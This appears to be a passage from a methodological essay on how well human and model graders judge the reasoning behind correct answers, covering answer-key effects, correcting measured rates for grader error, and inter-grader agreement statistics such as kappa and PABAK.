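There is no equivalent experiment on the 195 people. They caught 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers, but these two sets of solutions also contained different flaws. The belief-bias experiments give stronger causal evidence about people because they varied how believable the conclusion was while keeping the form of the argument the same.

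### Missing a gap or forgiving it

People did worst on missing steps, where their accuracy was close to chance. In one VAIR problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The solution correctly gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop and 25 miles as the answer, but omits the subtraction of 15 from 40. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

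DeepSeek-R1 overlooked nothing here but applied a more lenient criterion, as many teachers would. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" among the reasons for a score of 1, but none of the six worked examples is marked down for a skipped step. The stated reasons include shuffled steps, an invented premise and an arithmetic slip. One example solution also leaves out its last subtraction, but the explanation of its score of 0 mentions only the invented premise. Some of the people who gave a 3 may have seen the gap and thought it trivial.

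Missing steps could account for the graders' whole shortfall on right answers. Suppose the four flaws were equally common in the items they graded, and that they caught half of the missing steps. To reach 74.5% across all four, they must have caught about 83% of the other flaws, which matches their accuracy on the control sets.

The label of circular reasoning is also disputable in at least one case. The problem asks how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also states that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it a 3 because of that check. Sun and colleagues count this as an error because the solution never derives the answer. A grader could reasonably decide that 20 + 40 = 60 is enough to justify the answer, and mark the solution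 down only for the invented laws.

Psychologists have had the same argument about belief bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people examine the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion, and the other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their third experiment to stress that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, almost the same as before, so clearer wording alone may not be enough to prevent the bias.

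An evaluator can ask graders who accept a solution to fill in anything it leaves out, to find out whether they overlooked a gap or noticed it and accepted the solution anyway. A grader who adds the missing step "40 − 15 = 25" and still gives full marks has seen the gap and needs a rule about skipped steps. A grader who finds nothing to add may have overlooked it.

### How grading errors distort the rate

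Even fairly accurate graders can badly misjudge how common invalid rationales are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 right verdicts have invalid rationales, and graders perform like the people in the VAIR study.

| Rationales | Number | Marked invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 100 | 74.5 (74.5%) |
| Valid | 900 | 152.1 (16.9%) |
| All | 1,000 | 226.6 (22.7%) |

The graders would report that about 23% of the rationales are invalid, more than twice the true rate, and only a third of the rationales they marked invalid would actually be so. Most of their errors would be false alarms, because valid rationales outnumber invalid ones nine to one.

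If the evaluator knows how often the graders are wrong, it is possible to recover the true rate:

true rate = (share marked invalid − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.2266 − 0.169) / (0.745 − 0.169) = 0.0576 / 0.576, or 10%.

The correction is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the evaluator mistakenly used 12% instead of 16.9%, the formula would give 17%. The evaluator should therefore measure the rates with the same graders on similar material, for example by mixing rationales known to be sound or flawed into the batch. The formula corrects only the total, so it can't identify which marked rationales are invalid.

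False alarms make up a smaller share of the faults that graders report when invalid rationales are common. If half of the 1,000 rationales were invalid, the same graders would mark 46% of all 1,000 as invalid, and about four fifths of those marks would be right. As models improve and invalid rationales become rarer, the share of false alarms will grow.

### Right answers from students

Flawed reasoning behind right answers is rare in school mathematics too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a study of AI tutors, used 20,964 answers from students on the teaching platform Eedi, each with a short explanation. Expert raters had labelled 343 of them (1.6%) as right answers with flawed reasoning.

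In a typical case, a student asked for (−8) − (−5) subtracts 5 from 8 and makes the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. Two of the 15 questions account for 71% of such cases, and in both a common mistake happens to produce the right answer. Question writers could prevent many of these cases by choosing different numbers.

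A small model trained on the Eedi data caught 57% of the flawed explanations in the test set. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% and accepted 94% of the sound ones. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini would still raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case, but that figure appears to also count wrong answers as possible false alarms. Among right answers only, the ratio would be about 2.6.

Gemini 3 Flash was also tested on model-written solutions to competition problems, which is closer to grading rationales. It caught 93.5% of the reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

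The students' explanations averaged 16 words, so some were too short to judge. A follow-up in *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) added a grade for answers that need clarification. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, then identified 84% of the flawed explanations and asked for clarification on most of the rest. But it marked 18% of the sound explanations as flawed, which is about eight false alarms for every real case.

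The model had received a mark scheme that described the expected method. Without it, the model caught just as many flaws but mistook good reasoning for bad more often, with its false alarm rate rising from 18% to 25.4%.

### Giving graders the answer

Graders often see the answer key as well as the solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests how this affects model graders, using 237 solutions that three models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight models graded the solutions both with and without being given the right answer. When they were given it, the prompt also included a warning that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound.

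Having the correct answer raised the graders' balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. Most of the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share of errors caught rose by 30 points. A grader can catch these errors by comparing the solution's answer with the key. A rule that rejects a solution only if the two differ would score 88.8% on this set without any check of the reasoning.

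Graders caught about 52% of the 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning when they didn't have the answer key, and 44% when they did. This gives no sign that the key helps graders find these errors, but it doesn't establish that the key hurts, because with so few solutions the fall could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3). Across all solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the key and 59.7% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

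The catch rate is low partly because the definition of error is strict. In 8 of the 24 solutions, the model abandoned or repaired the faulty step. Another 7 had a false side remark, and 7 had a slip that didn't affect the result. Only 2 had no valid argument for the answer. One of these was for a question that asked, in part, whether fitting a mute makes a resonance frequency of a violin go up or down. The model answered "down" and gave the falling amplitude as its reason. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

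False keys produced much clearer results. The researchers told seven of the graders that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The graders flagged errors 66 points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 177 cases, a grader had pinpointed the first error without a key. Graders passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false key, compared with 2 when given the true key.

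Conversely, the graders flagged errors 58 points more often when a false key contradicted a sound solution. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a valid step in the working rather than the final answer. Such mistakes can happen in ordinary evaluations because published keys contain errors. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty reference answer.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

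The simplest remedy is to hide the answer key from the people or models who grade the rationales. The physics experiments tested this with model graders. Graders without a key catch fewer wrong answers, but this hardly matters if software has already checked the verdicts. Hiding the key also prevents errors in it from misleading the graders.

An evaluator can go further and hide the verdict. In *Thinking Inertia*, the model grader saw only the question and the text before the answer, and had to quote the words that supported its classification. It judged whether the text contained any reasoning, not whether the reasoning was sound. Savage and colleagues likewise blinded their physicians to whether GPT-4's diagnosis had been marked correct. Neither study had a comparison group of unblinded graders, so neither shows whether blinding improved the grading.

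Hiding the verdict is also difficult, since the rationale often reveals it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* includes a condition in which graders see one step at a time and can't look ahead. But one wrong objection then fails the whole solution. If a grader wrongly objected to 3% of sound steps, a sound solution with ten steps would fail about 26% of the time.

Another condition of the physics study tested grading the rationale first on models, too. Graders committed to a judgement, then saw the right answer and could revise. They pinpointed the first error in 41.8% of the flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% without it. But seeing the answer also made them withdraw correct objections. When a solution had the right answer but flawed reasoning, they did this 19 percentage points more often than when the researchers only invited them to reconsider.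 An evaluator can avoid this problem by not letting graders change their rationale grade after they see the answer.

The evidence on order in people is indirect. Evans and colleagues recorded their students' explanations, and Lambell, Evans and Handley summarise the pattern in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*. Belief mainly influenced students who began with the conclusion, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. But the students chose where to begin, so careful reasoners may prefer to start with the premises.

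Asking graders to name the faulty step would help most with false alarms. In the illustration above, 152 of the 227 rationales marked invalid were sound, and a second person could check a specific complaint about each of the 227 fairly quickly. Researchers have measured how well graders name errors, but these studies haven't compared graders who must name a step with graders who don't have to. Naming a step also doesn't prove that it contains an error, as the experiment with contradictory keys showed. The requirement also does nothing about flawed rationales that graders accept.

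The last remedy is to choose graders who can solve the item themselves. In their 2024 study of GPT-4V, Jin and colleagues found that physicians who answered more of the image questions correctly also found more flawed rationales behind the model's right answers. The rank correlation across nine specialties was 0.917.

The correlation is high, but each specialty had only one physician and its own set of 13 to 34 questions, and GPT-4V may have written worse rationales in some specialties than in others. There was also no independent record of which rationales were flawed, so a physician who objected too readily would seem especially good at spotting flaws. Because all nine physicians had the official answers, their own ability to solve the questions should have mattered less than usual.

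Results from models suggest that a grader can solve a problem and still miss flawed reasoning behind a right answer. In the VAIR study, o1 solved at least 94.7% of the problems but caught only a quarter of the flawed solutions with right answers. In the physics study, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best graders without a key, but when they were given false keys, the share of flawed solutions they flagged fell from 83% to 19% for Claude Fable 5 and from 84% to 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

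A grader who can solve the item knows the verdict is right even without a key, and may skim the reasoning. It is therefore safer to select graders by testing them on a trial batch of right answers, some with sound rationales and some with planted flaws. The trial also provides the catch rate and false alarm rate used in the correction formula.

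## Agreement between graders

When evaluators plant flaws in a trial batch, they know the right grade for every rationale. They don't know the right grades for ordinary model output, so they give the same rationales to two graders and see how often the grades match. Graders probably agree less about rationales than about verdicts, because they can check verdicts against an answer key. Three studies come close to testing this.

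### Verdicts and rationales compared

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) had mathematicians grade models' proofs on research-level problems. Normally, whoever wrote a problem grades the answers to it. For 18 problems, several people graded the answers independently, which gave 144 pairs of grades. Each grader rated overall progress from 0 to 3 and filled in eight yes-or-no marks. Excluding pairs in which someone chose "not sure", paired graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Their overall progress scores matched 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40.

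There is no published kappa for the logic mark, but kappa must be low. If both graders report incorrect logic equally often, they will agree at least half the time by chance, so with 66.7% agreement, kappa is at most 0.33.

Some of this disagreement is probably about how to classify faults. Three of the other marks cover invented results, conceptual errors and calculation errors, and one fault can fit several of them. When a model justifies a step with a theorem that doesn't exist, one grader may call it invented and another may call it bad logic, though both reject the proof. Schmitt and colleagues gave graders a space to note their own conventions. In their sample note, errors of theory count as errors of logic, so a grader with a different convention would mark the same fault differently.

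In the study by Ovalle and colleagues, two graders who couldn't see the model's final answer picked the option that its reasoning supported. They also judged whether the reasoning was coherent and contained enough information. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into models' outputs to see whether the models went along with it. Graduate students judged which answer each part of the output favoured (its stance) and whether the output pointed out the planted flaw.

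| Study | What graders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Is the end result correct? | 93.7% | Not given |
| | Is there incorrect logic? | 66.7% | Not given |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Which option does the reasoning support? | 80% | 0.70 |
| | Is the reasoning coherent? | 69.7% | 0.39 |
| | Does it contain enough information? | 79% | 0.53 |
| Han and colleagues | Which answer does the text favour? | 95.2% (model with people) | 0.92 |
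| | Does it point out the flaw? | 93.8% (model with people) | 0.70 |

The last two percentages compare a model grader with the students, while the kappas beside them compare the students with one another. The model's kappas with the students were 0.92 and 0.70, almost the same as those between students.

Only Schmitt and colleagues asked whether the model's result was correct. In the other two studies, graders judged which answer a text supports. This is already a judgement about the reasoning, though an easy one.

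The kappas also make the gap look wider than the percentages do. Ovalle and colleagues' graders agreed about equally often on the supported option (80%) and on sufficiency (79%), yet the kappas are 0.70 and 0.53. These figures imply chance agreement of about 33% for the supported option, where graders had several choices, and about 55% for sufficiency. Chance agreement differed even more in Han and colleagues' data. Model and students disagreed on 4.8% of stances and 6.2% of flaws, but chance agreement was about 39% for stances and 79% for flaws, because one of the two possible grades for flaws was much more common.

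Agreement on the remaining judgement, coherence, is ten points lower, but Ovalle and colleagues had only about 30 items with two usable grades, so the difference is about three items. The evidence that graders agree less about rationales than about verdicts therefore comes mainly from Schmitt and colleagues' graders, and some of their disagreement was probably over labels.

### When one grade is common

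ProofBench is a set of 435 model-written proofs of competition problems, each with an expert's grade. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used it to test model graders, and counted a proof as a pass if it scored at least 6 out of 7. The experts passed only 94. A grader who fails every proof without reading any therefore agrees with the experts on the other 341, or 78.4%. Chance agreement for this grader is also 78.4%, so kappa is 0.

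Kappa can also be low when careful graders agree on nearly everything. Suppose two graders read the same 100 rationales and disagree on six, three in each direction. Kappa then depends on how many of the rationales are invalid.

| | Mostly valid batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 92 | 47 |
| Both reject | 2 | 47 |
| They disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
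| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Kappa can be low or undefined even when graders almost always agree, as Han and colleagues found when they checked the quality of their planted flaws. Pairs of students judged whether each flawed text met the criteria, for example whether a non-expert might believe it. On two of the seven tasks, the students agreed on 9 texts out of 10, but kappa was −0.05. They had said yes in 19 of 20 judgements, so the agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, slightly above their actual 90%. On three other tasks every judgement was a yes, which made kappa undefined because the formula divides by zero.

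For such cases Han and colleagues also report a coefficient called PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. With two possible grades, it sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the graders do:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Across all seven tasks, the students agreed on 85.5% of the texts. That gives a PABAK of 0.71, while Fleiss's kappa was about 0.21.

But PABAK is percent agreement rescaled, so it has the same weakness. A grader who fails every proof in ProofBench gets a PABAK of 0.57.

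Han and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact of one grade being so common. That is fair if the aim is to confirm that most texts are good, but less fair if the aim is to count the bad ones. In the mostly valid batch above, each grader rejects five rationales, but only two of these are rejected by both. That should worry anyone measuring how often a right verdict has an invalid rationale, even with 94% agreement. It is safest to publish how many rationales both graders accepted, how many both rejected and how many they disputed, since readers can calculate any coefficient from those counts.

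### Where agreement on rationales is higher

Several studies report good agreement on rationales alone. Laban and colleagues had about 200 of their FactCC explanations graded more than once and found a kappa of 0.72 over the five labels. They call this moderate, while Ovalle and colleagues call 0.70 substantial, so these adjectives don't help in comparing studies.

The two clinicians who graded electrocardiogram explanations for Lee and colleagues agreed on 35 of 40 for GPT-4o (87.5%), with a weighted kappa of 0.76. They agreed on 34 of 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (91.9%), but the reported kappa is lower, at 0.67. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most items get the same grade, but Gemini's grades were well spread. Given the published totals and only three disagreements, kappa should be at least 0.79 under either of the usual weightings, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

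In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about a tenth of the proofs, and the two graders agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of all proofs in the corpus are correct. If the share was the same among the proofs graded twice, chance agreement was 51% and kappa was about 0.80.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into the official solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their weighted kappa was 0.76.

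Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. In the version used here, the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a one-point disagreement is penalized 1/49 as much as a seven-point one. On a second set of 50 proofs, the experts gave identical grades less often (51%) but were never more than a point apart, and the weighted kappa was slightly higher, at 0.78. Weighting disagreements by size makes sense for partial credit, but it can mislead for joint scoring, because the evaluator has to set a pass mark. If the mark is 6, a grader who gives 5 and one who gives 6 hardly differ by weighted kappa but disagree about whether the proof counts as correct.

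The higher agreement seems to come from giving graders a narrow question and something definite to check. Short texts are a weaker explanation, because the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus are long. Laban and colleagues' annotators knew that each one-sentence summary contained an error, and had to decide whether the explanation had found it. The clinicians compared a short explanation with a trace. Dekoninck and colleagues asked whether a proof was correct, and told their graders which omissions a correct proof may contain. By contrast, Schmitt and colleagues' graders had to sort faults into overlapping categories, in mathematics so specialised that a second grader might not know the literature. The studies also differ in subject, graders and models, so this comparison can't prove that a narrow question raises agreement.

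Laban and colleagues offer related evidence about agreement on verdicts. In an older set of dialogue summaries, three annotators rated factual consistency from 1 to 5, and their agreement was 0.67 on a coefficient similar to kappa. Laban and colleagues argue that nobody can say exactly what separates one point on such a scale from the next. For their own test, they had an annotator check one summary thoroughly and then judge many slightly edited versions of it as consistent or inconsistent. They estimate agreement with this method at about 0.9. Much of the gain probably comes from annotators not having to reread the document each time. Evaluators could grade rationales in a similar way by giving one grader all the models' rationales for the same item, one after another.

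### Why graders disagree

Some disagreements are slips. Dekoninck and colleagues had a coordinator look into the disputed proofs, and in most cases one grader had simply overlooked an error. Better instructions can't prevent that. The 90.4% agreement is also the basis for their estimate of grader error, mentioned earlier. If each grader independently misjudges a share p of the proofs, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

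(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p = 5%, but the assumption that graders err independently is weak. Suppose a tenth of the proofs contained a flaw so subtle that no grader noticed it. Both graders would pass those proofs, so the overall agreement could still be 90.4% even though each grader was wrong on about 15% of all proofs. The 5% is best read as a minimum, especially since people and models both tend to be lenient with reasoning that ends in the right answer.

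Graders also disagree when one of them lacks expertise. Schmitt and colleagues found that some grades were disputed because the second grader rejected a proof without knowing that a theorem the model cited exists and applies. The people who wrote the problems are less likely to make this mistake, so agreement between two equally qualified graders might be higher than the study's figures suggest. Adding a third grader from outside the field would not have helped, because they would have lacked the same knowledge.

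Graders may also disagree because the grading guide has no rule for a problem they both noticed. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which a panel of three model graders disagreed with the human grade. In its justifications, GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument and based its grade on a single technical point, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A sentence in the guide would settle that. Some other disputes came from the grading scale. The model graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so for a mostly sound proof with a gap they had to choose between almost failing it and almost giving it full marks. Of the 45 proofs in the full set that the panel passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

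The remaining disagreements are real differences over what counts as a reason. Schmitt and colleagues accept that mathematicians differ over what is useful or insightful, and their graders agreed on mathematical insight only 68.9% of the time.

VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues published in 2024, offers a way to tell real disagreements from mistakes. Its annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs with the same kind of labels as e-SNLI and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations.

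In an invented example, three annotators label the relation between "Several people are waiting at the bus stop" and "A crowd is waiting for the bus." One says that the first sentence implies the second. Another says it doesn't, because several people need not be a crowd. Both may stand by their explanations in the second round, and each may find the other's reasonable. The third misread "bus" as "train" and chose "contradiction", and will probably withdraw that explanation after rereading it. The labels alone would show that the three disagreed, but not that one of them had misread a sentence.

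Graders' backgrounds can also affect whether they agree. In the 2023 study *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard asked people of different ages and ethnicities to mark the words that justified a label, and found systematic differences between the groups. The tasks were sentiment and common-sense questions, where a reason is partly a matter of taste, and the explanations were highlighted words instead of free text. Backgrounds are much less likely to divide graders over whether a building date is June or August. But graders also have to decide whether true statements are enough to support a verdict, and a team with similar backgrounds may agree about that because its members share the same assumptions.

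### Before, during and after grading

A trial round helps find unclear rules before most of the grading is done. Before the main work on the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs, around 35% of them twice. The graders reported every small ambiguity they found, and Dekoninck and colleagues revised the instructions to cover edge cases. In the main round, the team continued to double-grade about 10% of the proofs. Graders could abstain when they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, and could mark borderline grades as uncertain, which they did for under 3% of the proofs.

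Catching slips takes a second look at the text. Partway through the grading, graders began to receive a list of possible gaps written by o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. They reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the lists biased the graders, Dekoninck and colleagues compared o4-mini's own grades with the graders' before and after the change, and found that agreement had not risen significantly.

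Grading guides written for each item help most where the rule depends on the case. For the olympiad problem above, the guide might list the theorems that a solution may cite without proof. For the bridge summary, it would state that a valid rationale must mention the start of construction, and that a false remark about the council's approval makes the rationale invalid.

When invalid rationales are rare, a random sample for double grading contains too few of them to show whether graders agree on them. If 5% are invalid, a sample of 100 includes only about five. An evaluator can instead have a second grader grade all the rationales that the first grader rejected and a random sample of those accepted, then weight the two groups by their sizes in the full set. The second grader shouldn't know which group a rationale came from.

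How disputed rationales are handled can change the result a good deal. In the opening section's invented batch of 100 answers, the two graders both accepted 50 of the 80 rationales behind right verdicts and disagreed on 16. Suppose a second model also gets 80 verdicts right, and the graders both accept 54 of its rationales, both reject 20 and disagree on 6.

| Disputed rationales count as | Joint score, first model | Joint score, second model |
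|---|---|---|
| Valid | 66% | 60% |
| Half valid | 58% | 57% |
| Invalid | 50% | 54% |

The first model is six points ahead under the lenient rule and four points behind under the strict one. Counting each disputed rationale as half gives the average of the two graders' scores. This is a reasonable single figure, but it makes the models look nearly equal and hides how much less certain the first model's score is.

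Adjudication can narrow the range. As in VariErr's second round, each grader could write down the reason for every rejection, and later both could judge all the reasons without being told who wrote them. If a grader withdraws an objection, or the other accepts it, the dispute came from a slip. Suppose this settles 10 of the 16 disputes, with 3 rationales judged valid and 7 invalid. The first model's score then lies between 53% and 59%. For the remaining 6, the evaluator can try to write a rule. If both graders can apply it and then agree, the dispute came from a missing rule. If they still disagree, a third grader's casting vote would produce a single score without making it more accurate.

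Adjudicators usually see only the disputed items, so any flaw that both graders missed stays in the results. Giving adjudicators a few rationales that both graders accepted would provide some idea of how many such flaws there are.

Evaluators should keep the grades from before adjudication, because agreement afterward is 100% by design and only the earlier grades can be used to measure how well graders agree. Totals alone aren't enough, as the clinicians' grades for GPT-4o show.

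| | Fully correct | Partially correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| Second reviewer | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| After discussion | 2 | 15 | 23 |

The reviewers disagreed on five explanations, but their totals differ by only one because most of the disagreements cancelled out. The final totals match the second reviewer's, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the first reviewer gave way each time. Grades for each explanation would show which.

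### How closely model graders match people

In 2026, Grayzel tested model graders on 200 olympiad-style proofs from the grading set that Luong and colleagues released with IMO-Bench. Grayzel gave the models a reference solution for each problem but not its marking scheme.

| Grader | Agreement with the human pass or fail | Kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
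| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The order of the first three in the table means little, because the table shows the best of four runs for GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model that averaged 85.1%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, another cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a higher kappa (0.72) than Gemma-4-31B (0.60). But on ProofBench, Gemma had the highest kappa of the cheap models (0.73) and DeepSeek had the lowest (0.61). An evaluator therefore can't choose a model grader based on someone else's test.

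Grading methods that agree with humans about equally often can also produce quite different scores. Grayzel combined three cheap models in two ways on the 1,000 proofs, 341 of which the human graders had passed. A majority vote agreed with the humans on 86.3% of the proofs, and a rule requiring all three models to pass a proof agreed on 87.9%. But the majority vote passed about 418 proofs, while the unanimous rule passed 310. In joint scoring, the same three models would therefore give a score of either 42% or 31%, compared with 34% from the humans.

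Ospanov and colleagues found weaker agreement between models and experts on their proofs with inserted errors. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models they compared with the two experts stayed below a weighted kappa of 0.70, a level some educational testers accept for automated scoring. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53, compared with 0.76 between the experts. These figures aren't directly comparable with Grayzel's because the scale and the kind of error differ. Stronger models have come out since both studies.

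In the study by Han and colleagues, the kappa for spotting the planted flaw was 0.70 both between two students and between a student and the model. Researchers often conclude from this kind of match that a model can replace people. It is good evidence that swapping a student for the model would change little, but it doesn't show whether the student or the model is right when they differ.

Errors in the human grades also limit how well any model can score. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5's grades matched the human ones for 90.8% of proofs. If each human grade has a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect grader would match only 95%. If GPT-5's mistakes were also independent of the humans' mistakes, it would be right about 95% of the time, as often as the human graders. But a model that missed the same flaws as the human graders would score higher because of those shared mistakes.

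In Grayzel's regrading, the unanimous panel disagreed with the human grade on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 graded a sample of 40 disputed proofs without seeing either side's grades, and agreed with the human on 22 and the panel on 18. If it was right every time and the sample was typical, about 59 of the 1,000 human grades are wrong. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, so this estimate is rough at best, but it suggests that errors in the human grades may account for a good part of the gap between models and people on such proofs.

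Removing the disputed items doesn't solve this. Ovalle and colleagues tested their model grader only on items where both people had agreed, which made the standard cleaner but excluded the items most likely to be difficult.

Inserted errors give a better standard for judging graders, because an evaluator can measure directly whether a person or model found them. Two experts still had to grade Ospanov and colleagues' proofs, since how many points to deduct for an error is a matter of judgement.
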